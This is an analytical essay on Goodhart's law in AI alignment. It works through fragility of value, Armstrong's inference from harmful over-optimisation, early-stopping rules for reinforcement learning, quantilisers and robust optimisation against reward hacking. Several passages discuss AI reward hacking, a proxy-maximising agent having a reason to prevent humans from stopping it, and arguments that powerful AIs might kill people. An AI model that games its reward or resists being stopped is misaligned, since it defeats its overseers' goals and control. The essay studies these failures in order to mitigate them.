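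Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith cites, doubts that small differences in values are so destructive. She compares the usual examples, which leave something out entirely, to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces learns them imperfectly, but what it produces usually looks very much like a face. She guesses that imperfectly learned values would likewise preserve much more than a written list would. She also thinks the argument assumes that an AI takes over suddenly with its values fixed. If people can keep correcting it, the important question is whether they do so faster than its influence grows.

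One commenter replied that "small" has no meaning until someone specifies a measure of distance. Two descriptions of value that seem close to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation, and the reverse is also possible. Another commenter suggested checking which image a trained classifier scores as the most catlike. Optimising an image without constraints to activate a neural network tends to produce noise and meaningless fine patterns. A system can therefore recognise ordinary faces or cats well and still give its highest score to something that is neither. This weakens Grace's analogy for an agent that maximises its learned values, but not for one that imitates typical good outcomes.

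A reviewer of the debate argued that the two sides answered different questions. Fragility measures how sensitive outcomes are to a change in the goals that drive them, so it depends on which changes one considers and how the agent behaves. In the happiness-and-beauty world, for example, halving the weight on beauty did far less damage than omitting it. Yudkowsky's examples are omissions, while Grace considers the smaller, scattered errors of a learned model. The 2ε bound proves her right about errors that are small in every outcome. The dispute is about whether learned values would stay close to ours in outcomes unlike anything in their training.

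Carlsmith also points out that the extremal argument applies to people as well as to AI. People's moral views agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity, and diverge in extreme ones. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common today with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. Given unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endlessly repeated experience that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else, or even a slightly changed version of themselves, with the future.

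Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent that optimises everything with no check on its power. People with different values already live together, partly because nobody has that much power. One commenter added that the argument implies ordinary population growth is bad for everyone alive, since it fills the world with people whose values differ from theirs. The commenter took this as a sign that the argument needs revising.

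In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson paraphrases it, the book argues that training doesn't reveal what a mind will want once it is powerful, so powerful AIs will want strange things and kill us to get them. He replies that the same argument would condemn any descendants whom culture or natural selection had changed. Some people told him that AI would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable, but he found neither difference convincing. He also suspects that training has some predictive value, and that people needn't exert all their influence at the start.

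Hanson's comparison shows that change alone can't justify the pessimism. It is weaker against the extremal argument, which applies only to an agent that optimises extremely hard and that nobody can correct. Human descendants with that much unchecked power might be dangerous too, and that conclusion, though unwelcome, would not be absurd.

Hanson's point about prediction matters more for perturbation tests, because a tester needs specific errors to try. In a discussion of his essay, Falk Lieder argued that evolution's apparent surprises, such as our taste for ice cream, were predictable. Animals evolve simple detectors for things that help them survive, and a new stimulus can set off a detector if it is similar enough to the old one. Researchers might predict similar mistakes in AI systems from the systems' training data. Erich Grunewald doubted that this could explain peacocks' tails, poetry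 or chess. He thought Lieder's account might show that such failures are likely without showing what they will be. A tester would then know that W is large somewhere but have no W′ to try.

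## What can an agent infer from knowing only that over-optimisation is harmful?

Someone may be sure that people would be worse off under π* than under π0 without knowing which error in V is responsible. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong asks what an agent could do if it knew nothing else about W.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the agent knows V and has a symmetric prior over the possible errors W, so each W is as probable as −W. The agent wants to maximise U = V + W, so it averages over the possible errors. Each W cancels with −W, which leaves E(V|π) for each policy π. The agent therefore picks π*, just as it would if it had no doubts about V.

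Now the agent learns that π* is harmful. By the inequality derived earlier, this means

E(W|π0) − E(W|π*) > C

where C is π*'s gain over the default on V. W and −W can't both satisfy this, so the errors no longer cancel. The agent discards every W that violates the inequality and averages the rest, weighted by their probabilities. If W̄ is that average, the agent now maximises V + W̄.

The agent will never choose π*, because π0 has higher expected U under every error that remains possible. Which policy it chooses instead depends on what this fact about π* implies about other policies.

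### A worked example

In an invented example, three policies, π0, π1 and π*, have V of 0, 9.5 and 10. Each policy's error is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

π* is harmful if π0's error exceeds π*'s by more than 10. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 14.1, so the prior probability of harm is 24%. When the difference does exceed 10, it averages 18.3. Both errors were equally uncertain, so the agent splits this equally, raising its estimate for π0 by 9.2 and lowering its estimate for π* by 9.2. It learns nothing about π1.

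| Policy | Expected U before | After learning of harm, independent errors | After learning of harm, errors of π1 and π* correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| π1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| π* | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the errors are independent, the agent switches from π* to π1, which is nearly as extreme. If the errors of π1 and π* have a correlation of 0.9, the evidence against π* is also evidence against π1, and the agent chooses the default.

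In this example, a correlation of only 0.04 is enough to make the default the best choice, because the agent knew so little about the default. People can usually observe the default. If the agent is certain that π0 is worth exactly 0, learning that over-optimisation is harmful doesn't change its estimate of π0, and the expected U of π* drops to about −5.3. π1 then remains the best choice until the correlation reaches 0.62.

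### What one inequality can rule out

A commenter on Armstrong's post predicted the switch to π1. The commenter argued that if W could be any function, the agent would find a very different policy that also scores extremely well on V by exploiting some other flaw. The inequality is no evidence against that policy, because a low W on π* gives no information about W on other policies. Armstrong replied, "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information".

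Choosing π1 is reasonable if the errors are independent, since its expected U is then 9.5. If the errors are correlated and the agent's prior leaves this out, the agent expects 9.5 but gets 1.3 on average. Policies that score very well on V often do so in similar ways, so a prior that treats their errors as independent will usually be wrong.

With enough structure, though, this single bit can be enough to identify the optimal policy. In the earlier example, x and y draw on the same pool, the agent starts at x = 2 and y = 10, and the proxy is V = x. Suppose the agent knows that U = x + wy but not the weight w or the size of the pool. Its prior for w is symmetric around zero, so at first it ignores y. The starting state is worth 2 + 10w, and maximising V leads to a state worth the whole pool, which must hold at least 12 units. If this is harmful, 2 + 10w exceeds 12, so w exceeds 1. A unit of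 y is therefore worth more than a unit of x, and the agent should put the entire pool into y rather than x.

This doesn't contradict the reader who invented this world and doubted that anyone could know when to stop. Nobody can tell from Goodhart's law alone whether a particular optimisation will end below its starting point, but Armstrong's agent has been told that this one will. It also knows that y is the missing good, and most of what it can infer depends on that information.

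The same commenter who raised the problem of structure suggested assuming that π0 beats every policy whose V is above some cut-off, not just π*. The commenter wasn't sure whether this would be interesting or just a complicated way to specify a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough score. With independent errors and a known default, the second description is nearly right. The agent takes the highest-scoring policy below the cut-off, so its choice depends on where someone set the cut-off.

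Neth's Actual Balance condition is more helpful. It rules out every policy that reduces a certain neglected feature to its minimum, however else those policies differ. It can still allow a policy that preserves a tiny amount of the feature.

Another commenter connected the argument to the optimiser's curse and thought it couldn't improve on maximising V when every policy is equally uncertain. Shrinking the estimates wouldn't help in that case, but the agent in the example changes its choice even though all three policies are equally uncertain, because the new information is specifically about π*.

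### Do more powerful agents learn more?

Armstrong points out that a more powerful agent can achieve a higher V, which raises C and leaves fewer possible errors. In the example, the inequality keeps 24% of the prior when C is 10, 8% when C is 20 and 0.2% when C is 40. He suggests that a weaker agent might get the same benefit by defining π* as a miraculous policy under which things go unexpectedly well.

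These percentages are also the prior probabilities of harm. An agent with this prior therefore believes that harm becomes less likely as optimisation gets stronger, which is the opposite of the usual worry about Goodhart's law. If it learns that π* is harmful when C is 40, it should suspect that its prior made the errors too small. If the errors grow in proportion to C, 24% of the prior satisfies the inequality however powerful the agent is. A tighter restriction on π* doesn't help the agent judge π1 unless the two policies' errors are related, and a miraculous policy may have little in common with anything the agent can do.

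### Where does the agent get its information?

One reader asked how an agent that knows only V could estimate the probabilities of different errors, since it would seem to need knowledge of U that V doesn't contain. If programmers supply a correction, they have to work out W′, and for a self-modifying agent they must do so for every level of capability. Armstrong replied to a related point that harmful over-optimisation is typical of the things humans care about, and that knowing this is the extra information.

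If people can know U only by measuring it, as in the earlier objection about Gordon's sense of beauty, they can compare V with U only on a finite set of cases. Another commenter pointed out that asking Gordon repeatedly may change his answers, and that an AI that chooses the questions could exploit his biases. The commenter added that even if his answers are fixed in advance, inferring a whole utility function from a finite sample is hard. Armstrong replied that knowing that a measure can be manipulated in extreme circumstances is still much better than nothing.

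Establishing the inequality does take less than measuring U, because people only have to judge which of two policies is worse. But they must judge π* without having lived under it, and they may be wrong. Suppose their verdict is right with the same probability whether or not π* is harmful. In the correlated version of the example, the agent should switch to the default only if that probability is above about 86%. Below that, π* still has the highest expected U, because the prior put the chance of harm at only 24%. Armstrong's agent treats the harm as certain, and the argument is much weaker if it shouldn't.

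### When ignoring the less likely goal is optimal

Armstrong's wider claim is that people's fear of over-optimisation reveals something about their values. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) supports this with a case in which there is nothing to fear. A robot can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate for the true utility gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and another gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and can't learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

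The small difference in probability makes the right-hand candidate irrelevant, which seems wrong. But even somebody who cares only about the right square would want the robot to commit to the likelier square, if they didn't yet know which candidate the robot would find likelier. If it could equally well be either one, they expect half a point per turn from a robot that commits. A robot that shuttled back and forth would spend half its time on the centre square, and only one turn in four on the right. They would object to committing only after learning the probabilities.

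Armstrong gives four conditions under which people shouldn't unduly fear this kind of behaviour:

- The agent maximises the probability-weighted average of the candidates, not just the likeliest one.
- The true utility is among the candidates, and nothing unfairly lowers its probability.
- The candidates are on comparable scales.
- If the true utility has diminishing returns, the agent takes this into account.

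For the robot, maximising the likelier candidate also maximises the average, because the two candidates never reward the same square and are equally easy to satisfy. This doesn't hold in general. Suppose one square is worth 1 only under a candidate with a probability of 40%, and another is worth 0.9 only under two others, with probabilities of 30% each. Maximising the likeliest candidate means choosing the first square, but the second is worth more on average, 0.54 against 0.4. Armstrong defends averaging against more cautious rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*.

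He considers the second condition the hardest to meet. Learning processes tend to favour simple explanations, and a true account of human values is probably complicated, so an oversimplified proxy will get too much probability. In the worst case, the true utility isn't among the candidates. The person who cares about the right square would then have no reason to agree to the robot's policy, because the odds were not even.

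Scale matters because a candidate with 1% probability that offers 200 points per turn outweighs one with 99% probability that offers 1 point. An agent with many candidates will therefore put its effort into the few that are easy to satisfy and not too improbable. Armstrong says putting the candidates on a common scale removes this problem entirely, though every standard method introduces small distortions.

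The fourth condition is that the utility function has diminishing returns. Few people would accept a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun. Armstrong models this by making each square less rewarding with use, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). He also gives the robot a slight preference for earlier rewards. The robot then returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither has zero probability.

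If the left candidate has a probability of 90%, the robot still stays left for about 3,000 turns before visiting the right square, even if moving takes no time. At 99%, it stays for about 4 × 10⁴² turns. Returns that diminish this slowly don't protect a true utility whose probability is too low, so the fourth condition can't make up for a failure of the second. A commenter added that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that getting it wrong would bring back a milder form of the problem.

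Rohin Shah, another commenter, noted that all this assumes the agent can't learn more about the true utility. If it can, treating its current best guess as final is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed.

### Compromise squares

Even when the four conditions fail, the damage depends on whether a compromise between the candidates is available. Armstrong adds a square worth 0.7 under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right one, and another with these values reversed. The robot now prefers a compromise when its probability for the left candidate is between 37.5% and 62.5%. A small error in its beliefs at most moves it from one compromise to the other, so it loses no more than 0.2 per turn, whichever candidate is correct.

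If each of the two extra squares is instead worth 1.5 under one candidate utility and −0.1 under the other, the robot always picks one of them, and it switches to the other when its credence in a candidate crosses 50%. Near that threshold, a tiny error in its beliefs can reduce the true utility by 1.6 per turn. Armstrong expects this more when goals are directly opposed than when they merely compete for resources. An example of opposed goals is keeping people happy and the negative utilitarian goal of preventing suffering at any cost.

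### Is fear of Goodhart's law informative?

Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, imagines himself as an AI that wants to do what people value but doesn't know what that is. He has learned to walk through a maze to a red door, where the episode ends. The door was the only red thing in that maze. Now he is in a maze with a blue door and a red window. The reward might have been for reaching doors or for reaching red objects, so he visits both. If the episode still hasn't ended, the reward may be for each turn spent beside one of them, and the best policy is to stand forever by the one more likely to give the reward.

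If his designers tell him that they fear Goodhart effects, he can infer that at least one of the four conditions fails. He already averages over candidates, so he concludes that the true utility has diminishing returns, that he has given it too little probability, or that his candidates are on the wrong scales. If it has diminishing returns, he has a reason to alternate between the door and the window. In the other two cases, he should revise his probabilities or his scales, and might still stand in one place. He can't tell which explanation is right from the fear alone. Armstrong would ask for clarification if he could, and would give up something to get it.

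His inference also depends on the fear being about the shape of people's values. One commenter on his earlier post thought it was mainly about control. Someone who takes up dancing as a proxy for happiness may waste time better spent elsewhere, but they can stop. An agent maximising the same proxy on their behalf has a reason to prevent them from stopping. If this is what worries people, an AI that responds by adding diminishing returns to its candidates has misunderstood their fear.

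In the discussion of *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong argues that if true utility were the highest of several quantities, most simple proxies built from those quantities would stay positively correlated with it. People expect over-optimisation to be harmful, which suggests that their values aren't like this, and that a large amount of one good can't replace the others. He adds that this expectation depends on how one describes the world. If each variable were already a balanced measure of several goods, close to the lowest of them, over-optimising it would do much less damage.

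### Keeping the usual signs of success

An agent may know what normally accompanies the things people value even if it can't list those things. Armstrong's example is an AI that has watched surgeons cut out tumours and has seen a score for each operation, based roughly on how few cancerous cells remained. The AI can cut out tumours with a scalpel, remove them more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. The laser and the acid should both score better than the scalpel, but the surgeons used neither. Copying the surgeons would be safe, but the AI could then never do better than a mixture of their best work.

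The AI distinguishes the laser from the acid by looking at what happened to patients after high-scoring operations. These patients survived the surgery, lived for years afterwards, thanked the surgeon, paid more tax, complained more about pain and were more prone to dementia. Some of these features are good in themselves, some are incidental, and some are bad, such as dementia, which was more common only because these patients lived longer. The AI then raises the score only in ways that keep the distribution of all these features roughly the same, which allows the laser but rules out the acid.

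This adds the structure that the single inequality lacked. Acid and incineration are different policies, but both deprive the patient of later life, so learning that one is bad is evidence that the other is bad too. In the three-policy example, a high correlation between π1 and π* represents this connection.

The method also preserves things nobody wants. The AI would make sure that its patients suffered some excess pain, do nothing to reduce their risk of dementia, and prod them to thank it and file their tax returns. If it weighs the features too heavily, it goes back to using the scalpel. Armstrong proposes asking people which features matter and which the AI may ignore. The AI would then improve the good ones only until their usual connections start to break. For example, freedom from pain normally goes with a good life, so the AI should stop well before it keeps patients constantly drugged.

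This approach is easier to adjust than a limit on the score itself, because people can more easily say whether they care about a patient's survival than how high a score is safe. But it protects only features that somebody recorded, and it relies on people's answers. Armstrong warns that an AI good at finding unexpected ways to raise its score may also describe them in ways that people find appealing, even unintentionally. He proposes that the AI start with small changes, ask people what they think of them, and remain more cautious than they request.

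## Can perturbed rewards show when to stop optimising?

An AI that makes small changes and asks people about each one, as Armstrong proposes, still needs a rule for when to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that some proxies help if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' law", but this only establishes that a suitable limit exists. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, derives a stopping point from just the proxy V and an upper bound on the angle between V and the true utility U.

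### Rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps. Such a process has states, actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the current state and action. U and V are now lists of rewards, one for each action in each state. A policy's utility is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1.

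For each state s and action a, the occupancy measure from earlier is

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure η, and the possible occupancy measures form a polytope. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions, so it is a polygon when there are two states and two actions.

In this space, a reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The arrow leaves out anything in the reward that can't affect the choice of policy, such as a constant added everywhere. The angle between the arrows for U and V measures how much the two rewards disagree. The rewards rank all policies identically at 0° and in opposite orders at 180°.

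Suppose training climbs V by steepest ascent, always moving in the available direction that raises V fastest. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path. In an invented polygon, V and U are arrows of length 1. V points straight up the page, and U leans 30° to the left or right of it. Training starts inside the polygon and goes straight up for 1 unit until it meets an edge. It then follows the boundary up and to the right to the highest point, moving 1 unit at 40° above the horizontal and then 1 unit at 20°.

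| Part of the path | Change in V | Change in U if U leans left | Change in U if U leans right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 40° edge | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 20° edge | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

Inside the polygon, training can move exactly along V, so U rises whenever the angle between them is below 90°. At an edge, training has to turn in a direction that still raises V but also goes right. The rightward movement lowers a U that leans left, and such a U falls overall once the edge's angle from the horizontal is smaller than the angle between U and V.

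In higher dimensions, the polytope has faces in place of edges, and training may meet many of them. U can fall on one face and rise on the next. Because the polytope is convex, the rate at which V rises per unit of distance never increases, so U becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

A fall from the peak isn't necessarily harmful over-optimisation. In the table, the U that leans left still ends 0.87 above its starting value. The 20° edge would have to be about six times as long to cancel the whole gain.

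### How often does U fall?

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated environments: grids, grids with a cliff that the agent might slip off, trees of choices, and processes with random transitions between up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions and set some entries to zero. They used one function as U and ten blends of the two as proxies.

The researchers varied optimisation pressure by making the agent act partly at random. One method adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward. The other makes the agent more likely to take actions that could lead to more reward. Both range from completely random behaviour to the V-optimal policy π*, and they tried 27 levels of pressure.

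To measure the damage, they rescaled U so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is then the highest U at any level of pressure, minus the U of π*:

drop height = max over pressures of E(U|π) − E(U|π*)

U fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure includes falls of any size and doesn't measure how often U ended below its starting value. It also depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. Real designers don't make proxies by blending U with random numbers, so 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

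The best predictor of the drop height was the angle between U and V, with a correlation of 0.29, but the fitted line predicts an average drop of only about 0.03 at 90°, including cases with no drop. Closer proxies tended to reach their peak later. Drops were slightly larger for agents that gave more weight to the future. The number of states made no significant difference. The number of actions had a correlation of only −0.06 with drop height, which explains less than 1% of the variation, though the researchers call its effect surprisingly significant.

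### The stopping rule

The rule assumes that the angle between U and V is at most θ. Rescaling U doesn't change which policies it prefers, so we can choose the scale that makes the error W = U − V as small as possible. The length of W is then the distance from the tip of V to the line along U. This distance is |V| times the sine of the angle between U and V, so it is at most |V| sin θ. Conversely, adding any W′ of length at most |V| sin θ to V gives a reward within an angle θ of V.

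Consider one step of training, which moves the occupancy measure by a distance d and raises V by C. A candidate error W′ does most damage when it points directly against the step, and it then costs d × |V| × sin θ. If C is at least this large, U can't fall. If C is smaller, U falls for at least one candidate. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

C / d < |V| × sin θ

This is the fixed-policy test from earlier, with the current policy as the default and the next policy in place of π*. The candidates are a cone of rewards around V, and a warning from any one of them is enough to stop optimising. The formula finds the worst candidate, so there is no need to test each one.

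In the polygon example, the threshold for stopping is sin 30°, or 0.5. V rises by 0.64 per unit of distance along the 40° edge, so training continues. It stops at the 20° edge, where V rises by only 0.34. Training never has to stop before it reaches the first edge, because until then it moves straight along V, which gives the highest possible rise per unit of distance.

The published pseudocode for the rule has its inequality reversed, so it continues exactly when it should stop. The theorem behind the rule is stated for angles up to 180°, but it holds only up to 90°, because beyond that every step lowers U for some candidate.

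Karwowski and colleagues add that the stopping point has the highest worst-case U of any point on the path. This is true in the polygon, but in three or more dimensions the path can turn sideways, and the worst-case gain since the start can then keep rising for a while after the stopping point. The rule still avoids every fall in U, though it can stop earlier than someone maximising worst-case U would want.

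### How much does stopping early cost?

Stopping before the 20° edge avoids a loss of 0.17 if U leans left, but forgoes a gain of 0.77 if U leans right. The rule can't distinguish the two cases, so it stops to avoid the possible loss.

The experiments gave a similar result. With a correct angle, the rule prevented a drop in true reward in every case. But compared with optimising V fully, it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The average loss was highest in the cliff grids and lowest in the random processes, where the median loss was about 0.1%. In some cases, stopping early increased the true reward, by as much as 62%.

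Stopping early helps only when it prevents a large drop in U. Among cases with a drop, the average loss from stopping was 39% minus 1.86 times the drop height, according to the researchers' fitted line. On average, stopping therefore does more harm than good when the drop height is below about 0.21, and small drops were far more common than large ones. In the four-fifths of cases with no drop, the rule could at best make no difference. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall in U is essential.

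They also give a limit on how much true reward is still missing at the stopping point. If both arrows have length 1 and π_U is the best policy for U, then after n steps

E(U|π_U) − E(U|π_n) ≤ D − distance from start × cos θ

Here D is the greatest distance between any two points in the polytope, which is the most that any policy could gain. The last term is what training has already gained. The proof assumes that the whole path runs along V, but it does so only until it reaches the first face. At the stopping point in the polygon, training is 1.81 units from its start, so the formula gives a gain of 1.57 in U, but the real gain is 1.04 if U leans left.

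### Choosing the best policy in the worst case

A policy that isn't on the training path may do better than any policy on it. The companion method therefore searches all policies for the one with the highest U under the worst reward in the cone. Split a policy's distance from the default π0 into a forward part, along V, and a sideways part, at right angles to V. For candidates of length 1, the worst-case change in U is

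forward × cos θ − sideways × sin θ

because the worst candidate leans directly away from the sideways movement. Using this as the gain in the previous formula repairs the bound. Karwowski and colleagues measure both parts from a fixed zero point instead of from π0. They also show that any local maximum of the worst-case score is a global one, which makes the search practical.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the same formula by another route. Their candidates are the rewards that have a given correlation r with V under the default policy, the set that Laidlaw and colleagues introduced. With V in standard deviations and G as a policy's gain in V over the default, they maximise

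r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

If r = cos θ and we weight distances by how often the default visits each state and action, the policy's total distance from the default is √χ². G is the forward part of that distance, and by Pythagoras's theorem the sideways part is √(χ² − G²). The formula is positive when G/√χ² exceeds sin θ. This is the same threshold as in early stopping, and the same bound that earlier guaranteed an improvement for the top 10% of a bell curve but not for the top 1%.

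In five test environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's own method, which penalises distance from the default. This is unsurprising, because they optimised worst-case return. Their policies also had higher average rewards, with less variation, over a large range of correlations, which is more informative. A second version of their method assumes that U is a weighted sum of known features, so people can see which weights would do the most damage.

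### Where could the angle come from?

If we assume that the angle in the polygon is at most 15° when it is really 30°, the rule allows the 20° edge, and U may fall by 0.17. In general, setting the limit too low can let U fall as far as it would without early stopping, while setting it too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary. With no information about U, the sensible limit is close to 90°, which makes the rule stop at the first face, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

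Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from how people learned V and how much data they used, or from expert judgements of U. The earlier objection about generalisation applies here, because judgements of familiar behaviour don't limit the errors elsewhere. The correlation r is easier to estimate because it depends only on what the default policy does, but it gives no guarantee for a policy that does anything the default never does. A guarantee therefore requires people either to know something about unfamiliar behaviour or to prevent it.

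Another option is to improve V whenever the stopping rule is triggered, then continue training. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that uses an expensive source of information about U, such as human feedback, to get a better proxy with a smaller θ. They prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for U if the source's error shrinks to zero. This may be the most practical use of the rule, because it shows when more information is needed, and the training so far isn't wasted.

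Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, bypass the angle and ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and any one prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses. A policy whose KL divergence from the default is at most K can then gain no more than

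σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the policy can't do better than choosing the best of those. If every response is relevant, a thousand comparisons support about 7.6 nats of divergence and a million support about 14.5. Aouad and colleagues found that a curve of this shape closely fitted the results of their experiments with language models. The formula shows where the gains must end, but not that U falls afterwards.

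People who can check U occasionally might stop optimising when it starts to fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this with a theorem that, under what it calls very general conditions, U either moves in one direction as optimisation increases or changes direction exactly once. This can't hold for every U. Suppose four outcomes have V of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and U of 0, 1, 0 and 1. If their default probabilities decrease steeply enough from each outcome to the next, each becomes the most likely in turn as optimisation increases, so U rises, falls and rises again. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), includes such monitoring among current remedies but warns that optimising less doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

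### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

*New paper* (2015), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a different kind of limit, the quantiliser, devised by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Her example of the problem is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if this causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the things humans normally do. It ranks these actions by V and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

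No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Let c = V − U be the overestimate, and suppose that it is never negative. Its average under the quantiliser is then at most 1/q times its average under the default. By the condition for harm, the quantiliser can't do worse than the default if

gain in V ≥ (1/q − 1) × E(c|π0)

This is another fixed-policy test. Its candidates are all the non-negative overestimates with a given average under π0, so it requires knowing that average instead of an angle. Suppose V is normally distributed and the average overestimate is 0.05 standard deviations. Sampling from the top 10% raises V by 1.75 standard deviations and the overestimate by at most 0.45, so U rises by at least 1.3. Sampling from the top 1% raises V by 2.67 but could raise the overestimate by 4.95, so U could fall. The guaranteed gain in U is highest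 when sampling from around the top 10%.

The limit on each action's probability also prevents the failure that heavy-tailed errors cause under a KL penalty. That failure occurs only if the policy can make an extremely rare answer millions of times more likely, and a quantiliser with q = 0.1 can make it at most ten times as likely. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* says that taking the best of N samples works almost as well. Best-of-N sampling makes no action more than N times as likely.

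According to the same comment, Taylor's optimality theorem is the important part of her work. If people know only that the average cost under the base policy is limited, no other method gives a better guarantee. The theorem is persuasive only to the extent that this accurately describes what people know, and it depends on two assumptions.

The first is that bad actions which V overrates are rare under the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization*, a blog post, justifies this by arguing that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates why this matters by comparing two proxies for five possible outputs, both of which overrate some output by as much as 0.9. One overrates rare, bad outputs, and U rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 as optimisation increases, then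 falls to 0.40. The other makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and U falls from the start. Even a policy with a small optimisation budget reached a V of 0.87 and a U of only 0.04. Limiting the distance from the default gives little protection in the second case, because a policy can make a common output somewhat more common while staying very close to the default.

The second assumption is that V never underestimates anything. If it sometimes does, large errors in both directions may cancel out in the average under π0, and selecting for high V then keeps mostly the overestimates.

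*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts quantilisation to an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. The agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold and stays there. If 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and at most 100 of them are corrupt, the agent has at least a 90% chance of choosing a state whose true reward is at least 0.9. An agent that chose the state with the highest observed reward might well end up in a corrupt one.

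Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error. They warn that people could keep relaxing the limit while performance appears to improve, then face a sudden failure. A quantiliser also has no particular reason to preserve quantilisation when it improves itself or builds other agents, so the limit may be lost.

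## Does maximising the average over candidate utilities remove the problem?

Armstrong would rather change what the agent pursues than limit how hard it pursues V, as a quantiliser does. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he argues that ordinary expected-utility maximisation can work well if the utility function encodes everything people know about their values, including how uncertain they are. Like his robot described earlier, the agent maximises the probability-weighted average of its candidates for U.

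### A thousand things people might value

Armstrong's model has 1,005 variables, which all start at 0 and can't go lower. People definitely care about five of them. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and investing x in a variable raises it to √x.

Between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning that they need more investment to reach the same value. Armstrong gives the factor as 40, but the results he describes fit a factor of 1,600 (a fortieth of the value for the same investment), so the calculations here use 1,600.

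He compares three utility functions. The first is the mean of the five known variables. The second is the mean of all 105 variables that people care about. The agent can't calculate this mean, but it can calculate the mean's expected value, in which each unknown variable has a tenth of the weight of a known one. The third is the lowest value among the 105, which represents the view that human value is fragile.

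The table shows what the agent does when 40 variables are stiff.

| Agent maximises | Each known variable | Each ordinary unknown | Each stiff unknown | Expected mean of the 105 | Expected minimum of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five | 14.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected mean of the 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.0005 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

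The first agent spends 200 on each known variable and ignores everything else, which is the usual Goodhart failure. The second spends about a third of its budget on the known variables and nearly all the rest on ordinary unknown ones. The post puts the second agent's expected utility at 0.12 to 0.13, which must be a mistake, because the first agent achieves 0.67. Armstrong still finds the second agent's allocation unsatisfactory because it leaves little for the stiff variables, which probably include something people care about.

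The third agent's behaviour depends on how many variables are stiff. If only one is stiff, that variable has a 90% chance of not mattering, so the agent raises it to just 0.07 and everything else to 0.99. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that none of them matters is about 1.4%, so the agent raises all 1,005 variables equally and spends 98.5% of its budget on the stiff ones. Armstrong thinks this is much closer to what people would want.

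Armstrong is right only if U is close to a minimum. If U is the mean, the third agent achieves 0.12, worse than the 0.67 from the crude proxy that ignored 1,000 variables. Allowing for uncertainty about which variables matter raised the expected mean from 0.67 to 1.15, but a wrong assumption about how they combine can lower it by far more. He suggests that a softer version of the minimum would also work and allow less conservative trade-offs.

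In the model, the agent also has a complete list of variables, and Armstrong calls producing such a list an important challenge. Another challenge is that people might want some variables to be low instead of high. If both directions are equally likely and equally important, they cancel in an average of linear utilities, as symmetric errors did earlier, so the agent ignores the variable.

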